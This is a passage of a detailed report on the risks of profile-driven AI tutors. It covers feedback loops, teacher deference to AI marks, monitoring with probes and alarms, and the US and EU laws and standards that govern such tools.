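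The loop can also mislead the developer. If easy questions go mostly to pupils with low estimates, a simple count of right answers makes those questions look harder than they are. *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade* (2025) cites research on this problem and adds that very few studies have followed an adaptive system's real data for more than ten years.

### Teachers' expectations and students' beliefs

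A low score can also affect a pupil through the people who see it. In one experiment, Robert Rosenthal gave teachers high expectations of randomly chosen pupils, who then seemed to do better. But according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021), Rosenthal found no effect at a second school, and only slightly over a third of the replications found one.

Jussim and Harber's review of 35 years of research, *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, concludes that self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom are real but typically small, and may be more likely to fade than to build up, though powerful effects may occur among students from stigmatised groups. A biased profile makes most of its mistakes about particular groups, so the average effect may be a poor guide to the harm it does.

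*Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2020) provides the best evidence on long-term effects. It uses American data in which two teachers each predicted how far the same tenth-grader would go in education, and compares students whose teachers disagreed. Higher expectations made students more likely to complete college. The 2016 working paper of the same title puts the elasticity at about 0.12, so raising a teacher's expectation by 10% raises the likelihood of completing college by about 1.2%, for example from 50% to 50.6%. That is a small effect for one teacher. But two teachers' misjudgements can partly cancel out, whereas a shared profile could push every teacher's expectation in the same direction.

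Teachers may also believe a label because somebody has written it down. Kashikar, Lüke and Grosche (2025), in *Effects of Diagnostic Labels for Students With Learning Problems on Teachers' Stereotypes*, gave 413 German teachers the same description of an invented student. Some teachers, chosen at random, also saw a diagnosis of "learning disability" or "special learning needs". Both labels made teachers more likely to think the diagnosis was correct, and the learning-disability label led more teachers to recommend a special school. But a label doesn't always lower a teacher's ambitions. Neither label changed teachers' stereotypes of the student, and "special learning needs" increased their intention to support the student's academic work.

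Students respond to labels too. Papay, Murnane and Willett (2016), in *The Impact of Test Score Labels on Human-Capital Investment Decisions*, compared students whose state test scores fell just above or just below the boundary between two labels. Among urban, low-income students, those with the better label were more likely to go to college. Not every study of such labels finds an effect, but a tutor can easily avoid the risk by not showing children labels such as "low verbal".

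### Staff who defer to the dashboard

Developers often answer worries about errors by saying that a teacher can overrule the software. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how well this works with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list of which answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

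When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too generous, the AI label made no clear difference. Younger and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to harsh AI marks.

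The amount of error that remained under either label matters more than the 22%. Nearly half of a three-point mistake remained even when it was attributed to a colleague, although the list made the fair mark easy to work out. A teacher looking at a verbal score of 82 has no such list to help work out what the score should be.

Explanations may make people more likely to accept an AI's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether examples of praise were effective. GPT-4 advised them, and its advice was wrong by design in a fifth of cases. On those cases, the trained tutors made mistakes 52% of the time without AI, 66% when they saw its verdict, and 75% when they also saw its written reasoning. They also often rejected correct advice, so their overall accuracy rose only from 70% to 73% with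 the reasoning.

Dashboards can also be hard to use. *Human-Centered Design for AI-based Automatically Generated Assessment Reports* (Latif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 automated reports for science and mathematics teachers and found that many take a lot of mental effort to understand at first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Profile errors are therefore more likely to stay if teachers can accept a profile without a click but must fill in a form to change it.

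### Probe questions

Monitoring has to collect evidence that the feedback loop between profile and teaching would otherwise exclude. The simplest way is to occasionally ask the student a harder question than the profile indicates.

Suppose one question in ten is a probe, set one unit above the tutor's estimate of the pupil. If the estimate is right, she has a 27% chance of answering a probe correctly. If it is two units too low, her chance is 73%. After 40 questions she has seen four probes, and the probability that she got at least three right is 6% if the estimate is right and 71% if it is too low. Getting three right is a good reason to test her again, but not enough to rewrite her profile. For the text rule, a probe would be an occasional lesson with the full text and a glossary, followed by a short quiz. Since most pupils with accurate estimates will fail the probes, the tutor should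 tell them that these questions are meant to be hard.

The mathematics platform ALEKS already uses something similar. In its college placement test, one question in 30 is an extra that the software assigns independently of the adaptive algorithm. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used these questions in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* to look for changes after the release of ChatGPT. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working with an interactive graph.

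Over the next eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. For a question that 70% of students used to get right, the share would fall to about 64% with supervision and rise to about 81% without it. The most likely explanation is that students practised with AI, and so learned less, and also used it on unsupervised tests. The ordinary adaptive questions could not have shown this as clearly, because the software chooses them based on how well each student is doing.

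The size of the fall under supervision is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%), and Rismanchian and colleagues didn't observe anyone using AI. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though the result doesn't favor the company. In separate data from ordinary ALEKS lessons, time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high school students, but didn't detectably change in grade 5, the invented pupil's age group. For older students, a tutor that relies on homework answers may now overestimate what they know, and at least some probes need supervision.

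### Fresh tests and expiry dates

Probes come from the same software as the rest of the tutor's questions, so they can share its faults. If a speech recogniser makes errors with a pupil's accent, it will make them on the probes too. So the school also needs an occasional test from outside the system, such as a teacher listening to the pupil read.

A retest should not start from the old estimate. *Learning Sequences* (2008) explains that ALEKS could begin a new assessment by giving more weight to results close to a student's previous one. This would require fewer questions but carry forward any mistake in the old estimate. The 2006 version began every assessment by treating all possible results as equally likely, which is safer for a check.

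ALEKS also has a built-in check on its recommendations. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015) argues that if an assessment is accurate, students should usually succeed in learning the topics it judges them ready for. This check catches estimates that are too high, because students will fail at topics they aren't ready for. It's much worse at catching estimates that are too low, because students will succeed at nearly all the topics that are too easy for them. Developers should therefore look for students who succeed unusually fast as well as those who struggle.

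Evidence from school tracking supports letting people revise a judgement upwards. In some school systems, teachers advise pupils on which level of secondary school to attend. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) points out that this advice can be self-fulfilling, because it affects which school a pupil attends and so how she performs. Letting teachers raise their recommendation after a standardised test improved its quality. The study couldn't compare advice given with and without test scores, so it supports letting teachers revise upwards after a test more than it supports testing in general.

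An expiry date on a profile score is meant to force a retest. Schools in Germany have to review a special learning needs diagnosis at least once a year, according to Kashikar and colleagues, and a second-language pupil's verbal score probably needs a shorter limit. If her true score is 82 and she gains half a point a month relative to her age group, she reaches the cut-off of 85 after six months. An estimate of whether she can add fractions might expire after a few weeks without practice. When the verbal score expires, the developer should have the tutor go back to the full text with a glossary, because the date has no effect if the tutor keeps using the old score until someone arranges a retest.

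### Teaching some pupils without the profile

Even a perfect record of flagged pupils can't show how they would have done without the rule. To find out, the tutor should ignore the profile for a random share of them each term, say 10%, and choose a different 10% the next term. Unlike a trial before launch, this comparison continues for as long as the rule is in use, so it can show whether a benefit has disappeared.

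A small comparison group needs more pupils in total. With two equal groups, detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations takes 784 flagged pupils, but with a 10% share it takes

(2.8 / 0.20)² / (0.10 × 0.90) = about 2,180

Few schools have that many, so developers would have to pool results across schools or years. Teachers can also distort the comparison, because a teacher who sees profiles for most of her class may start to treat the rest differently. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that education experiments tend to randomise students or classes even when they aim to change what a teacher or counsellor decides. If the profile works mainly through a dashboard, the developer should switch it off for all of a teacher's pupils, which requires an even larger sample.

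### Contesting a profile

Pupils, parents and teachers often have information that the tutor lacks, and each of them needs a way to act on it. The invented pupil knows that the text is too easy, her mother knows that her daughter reads novels in her first language, and her teacher knows that the tablet is slow.

- **The pupil** can open the original text at any time, and the tutor treats frequent use of that button as a reason to retest her.
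- **Her parents** can see what the profile contains, in a language they read, and can ask for a test with a person.
- **Her teacher** can turn off the rule for her with one click, and it stays off until new evidence arrives.

While someone is looking into a complaint, the pupil should get the full text with a glossary. Otherwise a slow reply has the same effect as a refusal. Someone also needs to check who complains. Parents who are new to a country may be less likely to challenge a school, so a lack of complaints from one group isn't evidence that its profiles are right. A lack of overrides isn't evidence either, given how readily the teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment accepted harsh marks.

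### What to track for each group

| Measure | What could be wrong |
|---|---|
| Score distribution | One group's scores drop after an update, or a group's scores bunch at the bottom because the questions are too hard |
| Missing data | The recogniser rejects more recordings from one group, or more of its pupils give up |
| Flag rate | The rule simplifies text for more of one group than their reading on the full text would justify |
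| Time in simplified work | Pupils in one group stay much longer than others with similar results on probes |
| Exits | Pupils leave the rule only when a teacher intervenes, and never because of their own progress |
| Overrides and complaints | Staff reverse the rule often for one group, or never for anyone |
| Later learning | Flagged pupils in one group do better on an unaided test than their profiles predict |

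Developers can easily overlook how long pupils stay flagged and how many leave that status, but they need both measures to detect the loop. Suppose the rule newly flags 2% of all pupils in each of two groups every month. In one group, a tenth of flagged pupils lose the flag each month, so the average stay is ten months and about 20% of the group will eventually be reading simplified text (2% × 10). In the other, only a twentieth lose it each month, so the average stay is 20 months and the share rises to about 40%. A developer who checked only new flags would find no difference between the groups.

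### Drift

A rule can also go wrong even if no one changes it. Drift is a change in students, content or software that makes an earlier validation out of date. Different changes undermine different parts of the argument for the rule.

| Change | What it can do | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new cohort with more recent arrivals | Makes the norms and earlier bias checks a poor fit | Bias checks by group, including one from outside the test |
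| A new curriculum | Makes the full texts harder or easier, so 85 no longer separates pupils who struggle | The study of who struggles with the full text |
| Leaked questions | Raises some pupils' scores without raising their ability | Replace the questions and retest the pupils affected |
| A speech-recognition update | Changes which words the software marks wrong, perhaps for one accent only | Marking checks against human listeners |
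| A replaced language model | Changes the simplified texts, the feedback and the marking | Teachers' comparison of the texts, marking checks and counterfactual label tests |
| A new cut-off or teaching action | Makes the earlier trial a trial of a different rule | The trial itself |

Developers can check a small bug fix without a year of research. Before releasing a speech-recognition update, for example, they can run it on a fixed set of recordings from each language group, made with parents' permission and marked by people. If the software's scores hardly change from the previous version's, the older evidence still applies. Developers also need to log which version of each component produced each score so that they can tell which pupils to retest after discovering a fault.

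### How Duolingo monitors its English test

The fullest public account of such monitoring concerns a test rather than a tutor. *Maintaining and monitoring quality of a continuously administered digital assessment* (2022) describes AQuAA, a system that checks scores every day on the Duolingo English Test, an online test people often take to apply to universities. AQuAA predicts each day's average score from test-takers' backgrounds, including gender and native language, and subtracts the prediction from the actual average. If this difference is more than 2.5 standard deviations from its average over the past 30 days, the system alerts the staff.

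One October, scores were unexpectedly high. The staff suspected that the November 1 early deadline for university applications had attracted stronger candidates. If so, scores should have risen at the same time the year before, the rise should have stopped after the deadline, and more test-takers should have said they were applying to university. The records matched all three predictions. This is a good example of how to investigate an alarm, but because the test turned out to be working properly, it doesn't show how reliably AQuAA catches a real fault.

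A tutor that copied the method would miss two problems. The average over the past 30 days moves with the scores, so a permanent fall stops looking unusual after about a month, and a slow decline may never trigger an alert. Because the prediction uses native language, it also includes any bias that the test has always had. If speakers of one language have always scored five points too low, the system predicts low scores for them and raises no alert. Detecting constant bias requires comparing equally able people across groups. Duolingo makes these comparisons for individual questions, and Duolingo (2024) lists them in a yearly evaluation along with a second fairness review.

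In *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer system that monitors Duolingo's supply of questions. It measures how many complete tests Duolingo could give before any question repeats. They recommend at least 20 for high-stakes tests. Uneven use reduces the real number, so a bank with enough questions for 40 tests counts as enough for only 10 if its evenness score is 0.25 out of 1. They also cite the common rule that no question should appear in more than about 20% of tests. A question can meet that limit overall and still be shown to most people at one ability level. In a tutor caught in the loop, pupils with low estimates could see the same few easy questions repeatedly, and their scores would partly reflect memory.

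Before any significant change to the question bank, Duolingo simulates tests to predict these figures. Human experts decide whether to retire a question. The dashboard does not yet include some of the planned analyses.

### Setting the alarms

A tutor could detect slow changes with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which von Davier and colleagues mention as a way to check whether a question's difficulty has changed. Let *z* be how far a group's average for the day falls below a fixed baseline, in standard errors. The software updates a running total:

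new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *z* − 0.5)

The CUSUM raises an alarm when its total passes 5. If an update lowers second-language pupils' daily average by one standard error, the total grows by about 0.5 a day, and the alarm comes after about 10 days on average. A rule that triggers on any single day 2.5 standard errors below the baseline takes about 15 days. It also gives a false alarm about every five months, compared with about every two and a half years for the CUSUM.

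False alarms increase with the number of checks. If the developer charts seven measures for ten groups and tests all 70 charts weekly at the usual 5% level, three or four will raise an alarm every week by chance. Staff would soon ignore them. Setting stricter statistical limits helps, as does requiring a difference large enough to matter, such as a bias of more than 3 points on the verbal test. With enough pupils, a half-point difference would be statistically significant but would change very few lessons.

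In small groups, by contrast, a real change can be mistaken for chance. If the rule normally flags 16% of a group of 50 pupils, chance alone could produce anything from about 6 to 26% in a given term, so a rise to 25% would go unnoticed. Pooling eight similar schools narrows the range to about 12 to 20%. When a group has only a dozen pupils across all the schools, a teacher should look at each flagged child's work instead.

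### Privacy and the power to switch it off

Monitoring by group requires data that many families would rather not give to a software company. The school district can keep pupils' language and disability records itself, match them to the tutor's logs with a code, and send the developer only group totals. It should also hide totals for very small groups, because if a report shows that the tutor flagged all three Somali speakers in a year group, their classmates will know who they are. When the report hides those children's results, it is more important that someone with permission checks on them individually. Speech is especially sensitive, and the parents in New Mexico objected to stored recordings, which is another reason to test updates on a fixed set of recordings from volunteers.

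An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. The developer earns money from the feature and may want more evidence before turning it off, so the school district should name a person who can suspend the rule without the developer's agreement. Teachers should be able to do the same for their own classes. Some alarms can suspend the rule automatically, for example when a new speech recogniser fails its marking check for any group. Suspension does little harm here because every pupil then gets the full text with a glossary. Turning the rule back on should require an explanation of what went wrong, a repeat of the failed check, and new tests for the pupils whose scores the fault affected.

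## What professional standards and laws require

No federal law in the United States requires an AI tutor's developer to run the trials, bias checks or monitoring described above. Most legal duties fall on schools, and the strictest apply only when a school evaluates a child for a disability. A European Union law covers many AI tutors and their developers, but its main duties don't apply until December 2027. Professional standards already cover nearly everything a profile-driven tutor does, but nobody can enforce them.

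### Who has to supply the evidence

The 2014 *Standards* from AERA, APA and NCME define a "test" as any procedure that samples behaviour and scores it in a standardised way. A memory game on a tablet therefore counts, and an estimate based on practice answers probably does too.

Under the chapter on *Validity*, a test's developer must supply evidence for the uses it recommends, and the test's user must judge whether that evidence holds in its own setting. Under Standard 1.4, a user who interprets a score in a way that nobody has validated must justify that interpretation, with new evidence if necessary.

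Suppose a tutoring company licenses a working memory test that psychologists use in diagnosis, and its software uses the scores to set the length of instructions. The company is the test's user, and it can't rely on the publisher's evidence about diagnosis to justify this use. Similarly, a school district that raises the cut-off for simplified text from 85 to 90 takes on responsibility for the extra 9% of the norm group who will receive simplified text.

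The chapter illustrates this division of responsibility with a district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The scores may accurately predict who will cope, but the children with low scores might gain the most from attending. The developer has to show that the test measures readiness, and the district has to evaluate the policy of using it for admission. A company that sells the test and the decision rule together should provide evidence for both. The school still has to check that the evidence covers pupils like its own.

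Three other standards bear directly on profiles:

- Under Standard 1.14, a developer who suggests interpreting a gap between scores needs evidence about the gap itself. Evidence for each score separately isn't enough.
- Under Standard 1.5, a developer who implies that using a score will produce some result, such as better reading, has to present the basis for expecting it.
- Under Standard 1.3, a developer who knows of a likely but unsupported interpretation has to warn against it. If teachers will probably take "verbal: 82" as a measure of reasoning, the report they see should tell them not to.

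These rules are demanding, and a developer who followed them would meet most of the requirements in the earlier table of evidence. But a company that ignores them faces no penalty unless a buyer, regulator or court applies them.

### The revision

AERA, APA and NCME are now revising the *Standards*. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues) reports that members asked for standards on technology-based testing and for coverage of AI, machine learning and automation. When AERA announced the search for writers for the new edition, the planned topics included new testing methods and possibly more explicit guidance on the misuse of scores.

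In June 2026, according to NCME's *President's Message* (2026), the revision of the *Standards* was on track for public comment in early autumn. That schedule seems to have slipped, since the only consultation open on APA's comment portal in October was about child maltreatment. Developers therefore still have no agreed wording on AI to follow. NCME's task force on responsible AI plans to produce briefs and checklists on subjects such as validity and fairness, but these will be guidance and not part of the *Standards*.

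The 2014 edition predates tutors built on language models, but the duty to justify a new use of a score applies regardless of the technology that produced the score.

### American disability law

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) sets rules for deciding whether a child has a disability and what teaching she needs. The invented pupil's score of 82 would probably not meet those rules.

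| Rule for an evaluation | Difficulty with the score of 82 |
|---|---|
| Use a test only for purposes for which it is valid and reliable | Evidence that it measures vocabulary doesn't show that it can identify a language disorder |
| Choose and give tests so that they don't discriminate by race or culture | The test may score second-language pupils too low |
| Test in the child's native language, and in the form most likely to give accurate information, unless that is clearly not feasible | The tutor tests only in the school's language |
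| Never use a single measure as the only basis for identifying a disability or choosing a programme | The tutor's rule uses one score |

Trained people must give the tests. If a child has a speech impairment, her result must reflect her ability and not the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure the impairment. A reading score based on words per minute would be hard to defend for a child who stutters.

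A school needs a parent's consent before it first evaluates a child, and parents who disagree with the result can ask for an independent evaluation at public expense.

Nearly all of these requirements don't apply to an ordinary AI tutor, because it isn't presented as a diagnostic tool. Since 2004 the law has also stated that screening by a teacher or specialist "to determine appropriate instructional strategies for curriculum implementation" is not an evaluation for special education. Choosing a simpler text looks very much like an instructional strategy. Software isn't a teacher or a specialist, so a parent could argue that the exception doesn't cover a tutor acting alone. The parent would still have to show that the tutor was evaluating the child for a disability, which is harder to win.

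An AI tutor's profiles can still create legal obligations for a school. Schools must find and evaluate children when they have reason to suspect a disability. A dashboard may give them that reason if it shows for months that a boy has very weak working memory and is falling further behind in reading. If a school psychologist copies the tutor's scores into an evaluation, all the rules in the table apply to those scores.

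Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 applies more broadly, because it bars schools that receive federal money from discriminating against disabled pupils in any of their activities. If a school requires everyone to use a speech-based tutor that can't understand a child with a speech impairment, the school must give her another way to take part, such as typing her answers. The school has this duty even though only the developer can fix the speech recognition.

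### Two judges and the same IQ tests

Two American judges considered whether schools could use IQ tests to place Black children in special classes, and reached opposite conclusions within a year.

In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), Black families challenged California's use of IQ tests to place children in classes for pupils the state labelled "educable mentally retarded". Black children made up about a tenth of the state's pupils but about a quarter of those in these classes, which taught little of the ordinary curriculum. Judge Robert Peckham found the tests culturally biased and barred the state from using them to place Black children in these classes without the court's approval.

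California argued that the scores predicted school performance. Peckham answered that an employer may reject an applicant because a test predicts poor job performance, but a school can't deny a child the chance to improve merely because a test predicts she will do badly. The state needed evidence that the tests were valid for this kind of placement, and it had none. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1984 under federal statutes, though it rejected Peckham's finding that the state had violated the Constitution.

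In *PASE v. Hannon* (1980), Judge John Grady heard a similar challenge to the Chicago schools. He read through the tests question by question and found nine questions biased or suspect, which he considered too few to make the tests unfair. He also relied on the rest of the procedure, in which a teacher had to refer the child, a psychologist had to interpret the scores, and a group of staff had to agree on the placement. These steps gave staff several chances to catch a misleading score.

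Grady's method was weak because a reader can't tell by eye how much harder a question is for one group, even if he can spot one about an unfamiliar custom. Peckham's finding of bias is also open to dispute, because it relied partly on the gap in average scores, which alone doesn't prove bias. But he asked a better question than Grady did: whether the evidence justified what the school did with the scores.

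It would be a mistake for a developer to rely on *PASE* if the tutor acts without a teacher, even though the court upheld the tests. Grady accepted the tests as one part of a process in which people could correct them, and a rule that simplifies text whenever a score falls below 85 has no such process. Having a teacher approve the tutor's decisions wouldn't fully restore it, given how readily teachers in the Greek experiment accepted harsh marks.

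### Civil rights law

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. It is strongest against intentional discrimination, but schools and companies rarely intend the bias in a verbal test, such as one that scores second-language pupils five points too low.

Federal regulations under Title VI have also covered practices that harm one group without good reason, even when the harm is unintentional. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court decided that private individuals can't sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to federal agencies. An executive order in April 2025 directed the agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed this kind of liability from its own Title VI regulations. This part of the law therefore gives little practical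 help to the families most likely to be affected by biased profiles.

The invented pupil has a better claim under the Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974, which requires schools to take appropriate action to overcome language barriers and lets individuals sue. Courts usually apply the three-part test from *Castañeda v. Pickard* (1981). The school's programme must be based on a sound educational theory, the school must put it into practice with adequate resources, and, after enough time to test the programme fairly, results must show that pupils are overcoming the barrier.

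Simplified text could pass the first step, because many experts would recommend it for a beginner. The third step is harder to pass. If the pupil reads simplified science for two years and never learns the vocabulary of the full text, the school's programme has failed by this standard, even if the 82 that led to it was accurate. The school would need results from unaided tests to know whether this had happened.

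### Privacy law

Privacy law gives parents some control over a profile but does little to ensure that it is valid. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), parents can inspect their child's education records, and a tutor's profile generally counts as one if the company keeps it on the school's behalf. They can also ask the school to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading. This helps with clerical errors, such as another child's score in the file, but less with disputed judgements. Courts have held that parents can't use FERPA to contest whether a grade was deserved, and a school could treat a score in the profile the same way.

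FERPA normally requires a school to get parents' consent before disclosing a student's records, but the school can share them with a company that performs a service for it under the school's direct control. Most tutoring software operates under this exception, without a consent form from each family.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's permission before they collect personal data online from a child under 13. Schools often give this permission on parents' behalf when the purpose is purely educational. The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment requires parents' consent before pupils have to take certain federally funded surveys or evaluations that reveal psychological problems. It could apply to a tutor that asks about anxiety, but not to a vocabulary test.

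A company could obey all three laws and still sell a profile that is wrong about every second-language pupil in the school.

### State laws

*Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* (Knox, 2026) reports that nearly every American state has moved to regulate AI in some way. Some of these laws protect children who use chatbots. California, for example, requires chatbots to tell children they are talking to an AI and remind them to take breaks. Only a few states have passed laws about managing AI in schools, and these mostly direct agencies and districts to develop their own policies. Ohio, for instance, gave its districts until July 2026 to adopt one.

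Oklahoma goes further: it requires an educator to review any AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom, and it bars schools from using an AI tool as the primary basis for a grade or for a decision to promote or hold back a pupil.

The second rule wouldn't stop the tutor from simplifying the pupil's texts, because that isn't a decision about grading, promotion or retention. Yet reading easier texts all year could affect her more than one bad mark would. The phrase "primary basis" could also allow a teacher to just look at the AI's recommendation and sign it.

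The review rule matters more for a tutor, because a teacher could check a fixed set of simplified texts in advance but not a conversation that the software writes as it goes along. If schools apply the rule strictly, it favours tutors that choose from approved material. A teacher could then confirm that each simpler version keeps the scientific ideas, but pupils would lose explanations written in response to their own mistakes.

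### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems by what people use them for. It puts duties on providers, which are usually the developers, and on deployers, such as schools. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current legal text, in which the high-risk uses in education are:

- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
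- assessing the level of education that someone will receive or be able to access
- monitoring students for forbidden behaviour during tests.

A profile-driven tutor fits the second use almost exactly. If it estimates that a pupil hasn't mastered fractions and uses the estimate to choose her next lesson, it evaluates a learning outcome and steers her learning. A developer could argue that a working memory score isn't a learning outcome, but few tutors would use such scores alone.

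The Act exempts some systems on the list, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, this exemption isn't available for systems that profile people. European law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and a student profile fits that definition. The European Commission published its own *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. According to the law firm Freshfields, human involvement can't exempt a system from high-risk status under these draft guidelines, so a developer can't avoid the rules by involving a teacher.

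Some AI tutors still fall outside the high-risk category. The second use concerns students in educational institutions, so an app that parents buy for homework may not be covered. A general chatbot isn't high-risk by default if its provider never intended it to assess students, but a school that sets it up for that purpose can take on the provider's duties.

#### Emotion recognition

The EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists 2 February 2025 as the start date for the Act's original bans, so this one already applies. The largest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

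The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in schools to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. An AI tutor in a school may not use a webcam to decide that a pupil is bored, but it may infer boredom from what she writes or from a run of careless answers. That inference can be just as wrong and have the same effect on her lessons, so the ban mainly protects against surveillance.

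#### Duties on data, oversight and monitoring

The provider of a high-risk tutor has to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of its intended users, and to check for biases that could lead to discrimination. A speech recogniser trained mostly on adults would be hard to justify in a reading test for six-year-olds. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider also has to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later ones. This risk closely resembles the loop in which low estimates of a student's ability lead to easy questions, which then keep the estimates low.

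Checking for bias requires data on ethnicity or disability, which European privacy law restricts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes in the 2026 amendments a wider legal basis for processing such data to detect bias.

The EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it. The Act also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Schools must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, so a dashboard that nobody has time to read shouldn't count as oversight.

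After release, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The Act doesn't list the measures that the provider of a tutor should track, and according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Commission still has to publish guidance on this monitoring.

The main weakness is that providers of educational systems assess their own compliance before release, without an outside examiner. A developer who tests for bias by gender but never by first language could sincerely conclude that the tutor passes. These duties also don't require a randomised trial showing that pupils learn more with the profile than without it.

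#### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for education as 2 December 2027.

Even then, a system already on the market is exempt until its design changes significantly. The original Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, which probably include state schools. A developer could therefore launch a tutor in November 2027 and avoid the duties for some time. Tutoring companies often replace their language models, so the length of the exemption would depend partly on whether that counts as a significant change.

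The General Data Protection Regulation lets families see and correct personal data. It also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Assigning a student simplified reading for a year might count as such a decision, but assigning one easy exercise surely wouldn't.

### Making a bias test a condition of purchase

Because the laws leave so many gaps, Knox, who worked at the US Department of Education, proposes that school districts buy AI tools that teach, assess or track children only if the tools have passed a bias test. Most districts already check a product's privacy before they buy it, and the bias test would be part of the same check.

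The first part would work like a counterfactual label test, but the evaluator would change the student's name and the clues in the writing to the student's background and speech. The second part would examine what the tool teaches about people, including which stereotypes it repeats. A tool that failed either part would lose its eligibility.

This is a good idea, mainly because it makes the seller pay to find bias before any child uses the product. It is also quicker than legislation.

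The first objection is the expense. Generating a few thousand replies costs little, but people have to judge them. If two teachers each compare 300 pairs of replies and spend five minutes on each pair, the work takes 50 hours. One district could manage that, but if all of the roughly 13,000 American districts repeated it for the same product, it would take 650,000 hours. Small companies would also struggle if every district wanted a different test. A state or a group of districts could avoid most of this work by testing each product once and sharing the results.

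A weak test is a bigger worry, because a pass could reassure schools about faults the test never checked for. Swapping names on written work would leave the invented pupil's 82 unchanged, and it can't detect a speech recogniser that mishears an accent, a verbal test that is too hard for second-language pupils, or a cut-off that nobody has tried in a classroom.

If one significant difference among 20 comparisons were enough to fail a tool, most fair tools would fail by chance. When evaluators change the speech patterns in the writing, the work is no longer identical, and a comment on grammar may be a fair response to a change in grammar. Evaluators therefore have to decide in advance which differences count as bias.

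A district's contract could require the company to report marking results for each language group, provide evidence for every decision rule that lasts longer than a lesson, and repeat testing whenever it replaces a model. It could also give the district the right to turn off the profile and keep the tutor. These terms would not protect a child whose parents subscribe to the same product at home.
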